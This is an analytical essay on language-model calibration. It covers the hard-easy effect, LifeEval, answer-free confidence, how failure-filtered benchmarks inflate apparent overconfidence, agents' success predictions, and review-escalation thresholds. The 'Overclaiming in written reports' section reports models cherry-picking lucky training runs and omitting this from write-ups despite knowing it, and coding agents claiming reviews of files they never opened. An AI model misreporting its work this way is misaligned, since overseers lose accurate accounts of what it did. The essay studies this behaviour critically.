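Michael and colleagues don't check the guess against one person's death. They use the life tables to calculate how often it would be right. For a guess *g* and a margin *r*, they add up the chance of dying at each age in the range:

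chance of success = sum of S(i) × q(i), for every age i from g − r to g + r

Here q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance that the person in the question lives to age *i*. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess succeeds.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions, while confidence rose by 46.

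The guesses were good. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models succeeded at least 53% of the time. Claude Haiku 3 was one of those ten, but its mean confidence was 80%.

The researchers then measured how much the overconfidence score rises with difficulty. Their coefficient is the slope from the earlier sections with the sign reversed, so it is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if confidence doesn't fall at all.

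| Model | Label in the study | Coefficient | Answers with strong signs of life-table recall | Coefficient for answers with no sign of recall (number of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | .053 | 71.5% | .053 (45) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | .092 | 71.0% | .080 (35) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | .180 | 0.1% | .177 (692) |
| o3 | Reasoning | .189 | 50.1% | .412 (36) |
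| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | .327 | 0.3% | .264 (483) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | .192 | 34.9% | .238 (261) |
| GPT-4o | Chat | .604 | 0% | .598 (706) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | .782 | 0.7% | .768 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | .874 | 7.5% | .875 (238) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | .941 | 9.9% | .896 (252) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | .996 | 0% | .990 (731) |

The coefficient averages .168 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and .732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident of a guess within 1 year as of a guess within 20 years.

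Two models don't fit the division. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a coefficient of .192 despite its "chat" label, and Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest coefficient of the reasoning models, at .327. On the logic puzzles, Flash got 97% right, like the best reasoning models, while the two Claude reasoning models got 42% and 45%. The labels may be a poor guide to how much reasoning each model did in these tests.

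Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found strong signs of this in at least half of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Their low coefficients might not carry over to work without such a table. But memorization can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose coefficient was .177 on 692 answers with no sign of it.

### Which artifacts can still explain the result?

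Linear dependency can't explain the effect here, because accuracy is a calculated probability and the researchers fixed the difficulty before any model answered. A perfectly calibrated judge would have a coefficient of zero.

Misleading questions are also an unlikely cause, because the questions combine ages, sexes and margins systematically and nobody picked them for surprising answers. The choice of margins affects the coefficient much less than it affects the average overconfidence score, which would be higher if the test had more 1-year questions.

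The argument that a rational judge would show the effect is weaker here too, because each LifeEval question includes the margin. A model might not know exactly how widely ages at death vary, but it doesn't need a life table to work out that a range of three ages is much harder to hit than a range of 41.

Scale-end effects could remain, because a true chance of 9.6% leaves little room for errors below it. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that these effects are small. If a calibrated model's reports varied with a standard deviation of 14 points, as Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, it would report about 12% on average when the true chance was 9.6%, and about 90% when it was 92%. The actual averages were 34% and 81%. Random error alone could raise the first average to 34% only if the standard deviation exceeded 90 points on a 100-point scale.

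Rounding doesn't explain much of the effect either. The chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their reports, but rounding to the nearest multiple changes a number by at most 2.5 points.

### Does regression to the mean explain it?

Michael and colleagues favor regression to the mean as the explanation. They reason that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder. Their data don't support the claim that the signal is noisy.

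A model that knew the true chance of success and reported it with a random error of 20 points up or down would report 30% on average for questions with a 30% chance, and 70% on average for questions with a 70% chance. Its confidence would be imperfectly correlated with its accuracy, but it would show no hard-easy effect. Noise in confidence produces the effect only if it also affects the measure of difficulty or if the ends of the scale cut off some of the errors. LifeEval rules out the first cause, and the second has only a small effect.

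Merkle's formula for the slope gives another check. The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged .94 for the reasoning models and .48 for the chat models. Together with the coefficients, these correlations imply that the chat models' confidence varied only about 56% as much as the true chance did. If their confidence had been the correct probability plus noise, it would have varied about twice as much as the true chance. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different models, but the discrepancy is large.

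The data fit what Juslin and colleagues call population regression, in which confidence and accuracy are only loosely linked even in the long run. But population regression doesn't explain why the link is loose. Michael and colleagues come closer to explaining this when they write that the models' confidence was not sensitive enough to difficulty. On LifeEval, this insensitivity is a real property of most of the chat models. It is much weaker in the reasoning models, whose average slope of −.17 is close to the −.20 that Juslin and colleagues found for people after both of their corrections.

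LifeEval may make difficulty unusually easy to notice, because the wording of its hard questions makes it clear that they require predicting a death to within a year, which nobody can do. Frontier tasks are hard because of the model's own limits, which the task description may not reveal, so a model with a low coefficient on LifeEval could still be far too confident on them.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

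Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. In a method modeled on Moore and Healy's quizzes, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the researchers' new method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model read the ten questions and, without answering any, estimated how many it could get right. It answered them in a separate request.

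Three of the nine sets show how this changed GPT-4o's overconfidence score:

| Questions | Accuracy | Score when it answered first (points) | Score with the answer-free method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | About 95% | +5 | +5 |
| College chemistry | About 58% | +24 | +21 |
| Expert chemistry | About 38% | +31 | +13 |

Most of the improvement was on expert questions. A line fitted to all nine sets has a slope of −.49 when GPT-4o answered first and −.22 with the answer-free method. Chance explains little of either slope, since Xu and colleagues list at least 100 questions for each set. GPT-4o remained overconfident even on the easiest set, so it did not show the underconfidence on easy questions that makes up half of the hard-easy effect. The researchers say their method may make models underconfident on easier tasks.

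In their results for the nine sets, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error by 43%, from about 23 points to 13, compared with asking for confidence alongside each answer. (Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, ignoring its direction.) They report the reduction as 58%, but that is the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people, but this depends on which people the models are compared with. In Moore and Healy's experiment, people's estimates rose by about 0.9 points for each point that accuracy rose between the hard and easy quizzes. GPT-4o's estimates rose by 0.5 points when it answered first. But in the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people's confidence rose by only about 0.4 points. These studies used different questions and scales,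 so the comparisons are inexact.

One reason the answer-free method might help is that models favor their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On a percentage scale, the models' confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answers were presented as their own. An answer-free estimate avoids this bias because there is no answer to favor yet. If the extra confidence were equal on hard and easy questions, removing it would lower the overconfidence score without changing the slope. But when 95% confidence is justified, the bias can add at most 5 points, so it may inflate confidence mostly on hard questions.

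Newer models don't show the same benefit. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. In mathematics, the average calibration error was 29 points before and 21 after, and AUROC rose from .61 to .77. This makes sense if working through a problem gives the model information about its difficulty. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence before answering estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence afterward can also draw on the reasoning and answer it produced. The results may also differ because Kale asked about one problem at a time and Xu and colleagues asked about ten. Kale's samples contained a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, so they can't show how the gap changes with difficulty.

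Asking a model for its confidence before it attempts a problem also doesn't prevent extreme overconfidence on frontier tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving open conjectures in geometry before trying them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its mean confidence was 62%, and it solved 9, or 10%. It solved three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%. The model had chosen problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, so some of the gap comes from selection. Its confidence was still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of .71.

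### Do newer models show the effect?

Overconfidence still tends to rise with difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on standard and hard tasks. Every model's overconfidence score was higher on the hard tasks, with an average of +42 points compared with +20 on the standard tasks. Only Claude was underconfident on the standard tasks, by just 2.5 points. This confirms the rise in overconfidence but not the switch to underconfidence on easier tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate difficulty from other differences between the two sets of tasks.

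Models can also be underconfident on hard questions, which reverses the effect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which were designed to be unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the models tended to report 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but the better models were right far more often than that and so were underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books, was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories.

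These models lower their confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable, but they seem to have more trouble with questions that look manageable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, found that they could identify the hardest tasks as hard. Below that level, their judgments of difficulty were only weakly related to how often they succeeded. If this holds more widely, the riskiest tasks are those just hard enough for a model to fail without recognizing the difficulty.

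Other models hardly vary their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. On the standard version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 83% accuracy, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. If GPT-5.6-sol's confidence always averages about 98%, it can never be underconfident by more than about 2 points.

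*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found similar crowding near the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100% on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95%, and was right 85% of the time when it did. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' reports still clustered near the top. The crowding comes from the models' tendency to report high confidence even when they are often wrong, rather than from random error at the end of the scale.

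### How much of a model's confidence is random?

Michael and colleagues asked each question once and turned off the randomness in the output of every model except o3, so their study can't measure response error.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran three open reasoning models ten times on every question. They compared confidence from a single run with the average from up to eight runs, counting only the runs that gave the most common answer. In mathematics, AUROC rose from .71 with one run to .81 with eight. It rose by 4 to 5 points in the sciences and humanities. Averaging therefore removes some of the randomness in a single confidence report. However, each run produced new reasoning and sometimes a new answer, so the variation isn't only error in reporting a fixed belief. AUROC also doesn't measure whether averaging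 flattens the hard-easy slope.

Researchers can isolate the error better by keeping the answer fixed and asking about it in different words. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts changed confidence enough to alter which answers passed a threshold. In small models, this variation can overwhelm the signal. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number, a verbal label, or a choice between answering and declining. The rank correlations between these measures ranged from −.07 to .25. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical reports, but in 27% of those cases they declined to answer when a wrong answer would lose them points.

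Larger models are more consistent, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026). The direction of the error may also stay the same when its size changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that changing how the models were asked never turned overconfidence into underconfidence, or the reverse, in any of five models. In four of them, the score moved by less than 10 points. Random error of this kind makes individual reports unreliable, but it is too small to explain scores of +40 on hard tasks.

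### A test that would settle the question

LifeEval fixes difficulty in advance and removes luck, but it runs each question only once and covers a single unusual task. A better test would apply the same safeguards to ordinary work in four steps.

1. **Fix the difficulty first.** Researchers define perhaps 20 task classes, from routine to frontier, and draw 200 tasks at random from each. They estimate the difficulty of each class without using the tested model's answers. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, do this for individual questions by counting how many other models get them wrong. Their measure has a rank correlation of .35 to .54 with human-based difficulty ratings. But models can share a mistaken belief, so choosing the tasks that most models fail could fill a test with misleading questions. Random drawing within each class avoids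 this.

2. **Ask repeatedly about the same answer.** The model does each task once. Researchers then ask for its confidence in that fixed answer ten times, in separate conversations and with several equivalent wordings, and take the median. The spread of the ten reports measures the response error. The median also deals with most of the scale-end effect. If a model's belief is 95% and its errors are as likely to go up as down, cutting off reports at 100% lowers the mean but leaves the median at about 95%.

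3. **Split each class in half.** Researchers divide the tasks in each class at random into halves A and B, and calculate mean confidence and accuracy for each half. Across the classes, the slope is:

   slope = cov(confidence in A, accuracy in B) / cov(accuracy in A, accuracy in B) − 1

Luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, so it doesn't bias either covariance. Suppose the first covariance is 90 and the second is 225. Confidence then rises by 0.4 points for each point of accuracy, so the slope is −.6. If researchers instead used the variance of accuracy within one half, luck might inflate it to 300, and the slope would be −.7. Unlike the split-half correction that Juslin and colleagues used, this method doesn't flatten a real slope. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses the same kind of covariance to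 remove sampling noise from survey data before measuring how much models understate differences between societies.

4. **Tell the model how often it succeeds.** Researchers repeat the confidence questions on new tasks, after telling the model its past success rate in each class.

If the hard-easy effect in models is an artifact, the slope in the third step should be close to zero. With 20 classes whose true accuracy varies by 15 points, chance would typically move it by only about .04. If the slope is clearly negative, the fourth step helps to explain why. A model that reasons well but lacked information about how hard the tasks were should correct its confidence once it is given its success rates, and the slope should nearly disappear. A model that is insensitive to difficulty will still be too confident on the frontier tasks, even when it is given its record of failures.

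## Are the hard tasks given to AI a selected sample?

The test proposed above draws tasks at random because picking out the ones that models fail can by itself make models look overconfident. Gigerenzer and colleagues made a similar argument about quiz writers who like surprising answers. Builders of some AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, went further by trying each question on existing models and keeping the ones that models got wrong. Overconfidence on such a benchmark is a poor guide to overconfidence on a company's frontier tasks unless those tasks were filtered in a similar way.

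### Benchmarks built from models' failures

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed, which human experts then reviewed.

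The contributors knew the right answer and, unlike ordinary quiz writers, could see how the models responded, revise the question, and try again. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices.

OpenAI's SimpleQA used a milder filter. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project all four models were versions of GPT-4, but toward the end the researchers replaced one with a GPT-3.5 model to make the questions slightly easier.

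### Why a filter makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 500 of them and gets 450 right, and gives 50% on the other 500 and gets 250 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A test writer then keeps only the 300 questions that A got wrong. A's mean confidence on these is 57%, but if it gives the same answers again, it will get none of them right.

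Model B is as accurate as A and gives each question the same confidence, but the test writer didn't use B to filter the questions. B's score on the 300 questions depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as A.

| Questions | Model | Mean confidence | Proportion correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | A or B | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| The 300 that A got wrong | A | 57% | 0% | +57 |
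| The 300 that A got wrong | B, if its mistakes are unrelated to A's | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| The 300 that A got wrong | B, if it makes the same mistakes as A | 57% | 0% | +57 |

If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, the filtered test is harder for B than the full set, but B's confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. Models learn from much of the same text, so real cases probably fall between these two extremes. The distortion should therefore be weaker for models that weren't used to filter the test, especially if they have little in common with the ones that were.

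A stricter filter creates more apparent overconfidence. Suppose four calibrated models are 80% confident in every answer and make unrelated mistakes. A rule like SimpleQA's, which requires at least one wrong answer out of four, keeps 59% of the questions. Each model's original answers are right on 66% of those, so its overconfidence score is +14 points. If all four answers had to be wrong, as with the short-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the score would be +80 points.

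### Do models outside the filter look less overconfident?

There is some evidence that a test filtered using one model is hardest for related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model at a time to filter a test, then ranked various models on the remaining questions. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but a model that loses accuracy this way will look more overconfident unless its confidence also falls.

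The first results for Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough test of the prediction, because Phan and colleagues also tested four models they hadn't used in the filter. They measured calibration error as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | In the filter? | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
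| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80 |

The calibration error averages 86 points for the filter models and about 81 for the outside models. The difference is in the predicted direction, but three of the four outside models are reasoning models, compared with one of the four filter models. Grok 2, the only outside model that isn't a reasoning model, did about as badly as GPT-4o. One reason may be that the filter was broad. If up to six models from three companies fail a question, a seventh will probably fail it too.

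The filter alone can't easily explain errors this large. GPT-4o's results imply that its mean confidence was between about 82% and 92%. About 19% of the contributors' attempts passed the filter, so GPT-4o must have been wrong on roughly that share or more. If it had been calibrated on all the attempts, its confidence on the questions that passed could have averaged at most about 81%. Even that would require it to have reported 81% every time, because a calibrated model whose confidence varies is less confident, on average, where it is wrong. This calculation is not in the paper and is only approximate, since it ignores the experts' later choice among the 13,000 questions. It suggests that GPT-4o was already overconfident before the filter made it look worse.

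Two other features of the exam inflate the errors for every model, including those that weren't used to filter the questions. The grader is told to record a confidence of 100% if the model doesn't give one. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of them, whereas Wei and colleagues put the error rate for SimpleQA at about 3%. A question with a wrong official answer passes the filter easily, because any model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

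SimpleQA provides separate evidence that filtering isn't the whole cause. Wei and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was consistently too high. But when confidence was measured by agreement among 100 repeated answers, o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same benchmark. The filter's effect on o1-preview's accuracy can't explain why one measure of confidence was too high and the other wasn't.

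They also checked whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, and they concluded that the benchmark is probably hard for frontier models in general. Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, presumably those where its confidence was lowest, and was right more often than GPT-4o on the questions it attempted (45% against 38%).

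All of these models are old, and calibration on Humanity's Last Exam may improve for reasons that have little to do with better judgment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models still had calibration errors above 70%. But a model that gets half the questions right can't have an overconfidence score above +50 points, however confident it is. The paper also points out that a model that is always wrong would have no calibration error if it always reported 0% confidence. Similarly, a model that recognized the exam could report a few percent for every answer and look well calibrated, while remaining just as overconfident at work.

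### Hard beforehand or hard by outcome

People can label a task hard before the model starts, based on its type, novelty or length, or afterward, because the model failed. Only labels assigned beforehand can support a claim that the model is miscalibrated in use.

Suppose a company has a model carry out 100 data migrations. The model is 80% confident in each one, and 80 succeed. An engineer who looks only at the 20 failures will see that the model was 80% confident in all of them. This doesn't show that it is overconfident on hard migrations, because a perfectly calibrated model would produce the same result. Now suppose the engineer had noted in advance which 20 migrations involved an undocumented system, and only 10 of those succeeded. The model would have an overconfidence score of +30 points on a class of tasks that the company can recognize next time. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise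 estimate, but the comparison is fair because the engineer identified them before seeing the results. LifeEval's results are likewise better evidence of miscalibration than those from Humanity's Last Exam, because the margin fixes the difficulty before the model answers.

Someone else's failure at a task can still be a label known beforehand. Many people had presumably tried the open geometry conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted, so anyone could have known they were hard before the model began. Similarly, a company might try each task on a cheap model first and send only the failures to a stronger one. The stronger model is then like model B, and may be overconfident because it shares the cheap model's mistakes. That overconfidence matters to the company because it will recur whenever tasks reach the stronger model this way, though it may not apply to tasks sent there directly.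 Retrying a task that the same model has already failed is more like giving model A its own 300 mistakes.

Much real work isn't filtered this way, because people assign tasks that they need done. Selection can even favor easier tasks if users stop giving a model the kinds of work they have seen it fail at. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organization, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards the organization expects of people. The tasks were difficult for the models even though they were ordinary work for the staff. The score measures the quality of the work, not the models' confidence in it, so other studies are needed to test whether models can predict their own failures.

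### Agents' predictions on software work

The closest evidence comes from coding agents, models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. Solutions average 107 lines across about four files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) lists three principles behind the benchmark: diverse real-world tasks, challenging changes to several files, and preventing models from having seen the answers in training. None of these depends on whether a model fails, so the tasks are better described as judged hard in advance than as selected because models failed them.

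One copy of each model did the work. Other copies, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success at different stages. The first estimate came before the work began and was based only on the task description and the existing software. After the work, one copy reviewed the finished change, and another looked for bugs in it before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before the work | Mean estimate after a standard review | Mean estimate after a search for bugs |
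|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate in the table is at least 20 points too high. Kaddour and colleagues drew the tasks at random and counted both successes and failures, so filtering on these models' own mistakes can't explain the gap. The models were also too optimistic about many of the same tasks. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

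Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on solved and failed tasks (11 and 12 points), so looking for bugs didn't help tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed tasks, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

The estimates were poor at separating successes from failures at every stage. AUROC for the estimates made before the work was .62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, .53 for Gemini and .64 for Claude. After a standard review, it fell to .58, .51 and .55. The drop is surprising because the reviewer had more information, but it is within the range of chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success before the work because it might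 not know the exact name of a browser setting, then gave 82% after seeing a tidy solution that turned out to be wrong.

They also rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates statistically, which cut the average calibration error from 42 points to 1. Because the AUROC was only .58, most of the rescaled estimates must be close to the overall success rate of 35%, much like Anna's 70% for every answer.

Of the confidence estimates for failed tasks, 62% were at least 70%, but only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because it sorts the tasks by outcome, and even a calibrated model would have been confident about some of its failures. Comparing mean confidence with the success rate on all 100 tasks avoids this problem.

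*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found similar overconfidence in older models. In one experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

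In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every step. All ten were overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the rest. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, even though they failed many of the tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through, Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate instead fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, 10 points below its actual success rate. It fell on successful and failed tasks alike. The results may differ because the Sonnet models rated their work as they did it, while a separate copy of Opus read the record of the work and had instructions to look for signs of confusion.

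Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and saw the outcome of those it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of them, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, which made their choices worse.

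The size of the overconfidence in the contract experiment is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. This is a mild form of selection by outcome. On a test made of equal numbers of model A's right and wrong answers, A's mean confidence would be 66%, so it would look overconfident by 16 points. A model that used its earlier results should have corrected for this over the nine contracts, but every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. The experiment with all 1,140 tasks avoids this problem.

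These studies show that agents can be badly overconfident even when nobody selected the tasks based on the agent's failures. They don't establish a hard-easy effect, because that would require comparing the same agents on easier and harder classes of task. Kaddour and colleagues tested only one class. Barkan and colleagues used both short and long tasks, but changed the procedure as well as the difficulty.

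### Overclaiming in written reports

Agents can also mislead reviewers without giving a confidence figure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, so the task's novelty made it hard before either model attempted it. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

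Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Choosing the luckiest runs makes a useless method look effective. This is the reverse of building a benchmark from failures, which makes a calibrated model look overconfident.

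This is overclaiming, but the test produced no overconfidence score because neither write-up gave a probability of being correct that the researchers could compare with a success rate. Both models recognized in their working notes that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Their private estimates may therefore have been more accurate than their reports, and better calibration wouldn't necessarily have made the reports honest.

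Overclaiming also occurs on much simpler work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

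## Does the cause of the effect matter for deciding what to escalate?

A company pays for a review whether or not the review finds an error, so it should escalate a task only when it expects the review to save more than it costs. The expected saving depends on the chance that the model is wrong, and the causes of the hard-easy effect distort the model's estimate of that chance in different ways. Moving the confidence threshold for escalation corrects some of these distortions, but no single threshold corrects the others.

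### When a review is worth its cost

A review helps only if the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. A company should therefore escalate a task when:

P(model is wrong) × P(reviewer corrects the error) × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $16, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. If an output has a 70% chance of being right, a review saves .3 × .8 × $100 = $24 on average, so it is worth $16. If the chance is 90%, the review saves only $8. To find the break-even point, let *q* be the chance that the output is right, *v* the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. The rule becomes:

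escalate if q < 1 − c/(v × L)

Here the threshold is 1 − 16/80, or 80%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that reviewers are always right, which makes the threshold 1 − c/L. They prove that this threshold has the lowest expected cost for a perfectly calibrated model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes. If a share *r* of outputs is still wrong after review, the threshold is 1 − r − c/L. With the same costs and *r* = 10%, it is 74%. If the formula gives zero or less, no output is worth reviewing.

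This matters for frontier tasks because reviewers may also find them hard. If reviewers corrected only 40% of the errors on frontier tasks, the threshold for those tasks would fall from 80% to 60%, and if they corrected 16% or fewer, review would never be worth its cost. A higher cost of error would raise the threshold again. Even a perfectly calibrated model may therefore need different thresholds for different kinds of task. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the similar point that in yes-or-no decisions, the threshold should depend on which answer the model gave if a missed case costs more than a false alarm.

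When reviewers don't have time for every task that the rule selects, the company should start with the largest expected savings. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested starting with the most likely errors instead. They built a set of 360 wrong and 360 correct answers to financial and scientific questions, and allowed 144 reviews. They ranked the answers first by the estimated chance of error alone, and then by a score that also included how easy the error would be to correct and how much harm it would do. Under both rankings, nearly all the reviews went to wrong answers, but the first selected about 43 errors that could be fixed from the available evidence and the second about 102. The second also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to fix. Park and colleagues used fixed rules to decide which errors were fixable, so the experiment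 doesn't show how well human reviewers would have done.

If the model itself decides when to escalate, it may apply the wrong threshold even when its confidence is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction rule and its accuracy for each case, then found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, behaved as if it were 97% accurate when it wasn't given an accuracy figure. But it escalated so readily that its estimated threshold was above 100%, so correcting its overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

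### Chow's rule and its assumption

The rule for escalation goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Under Chow's rule, if the most probable reading of a character has a probability below a threshold, the machine rejects the character and leaves it for someone else to identify. In 1970 Chow proved that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections.

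Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that the proof assumes the machine knows the probabilities exactly. They argue that if the probabilities contain significant errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off. But this depends on the kind of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule uses only which side of the threshold a probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, a true figure of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%. A model can report the wrong number for every task and still be useful, if some cut-off on its reports separates the tasks worth reviewing from the rest.

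### First case: compressed confidence in the right order

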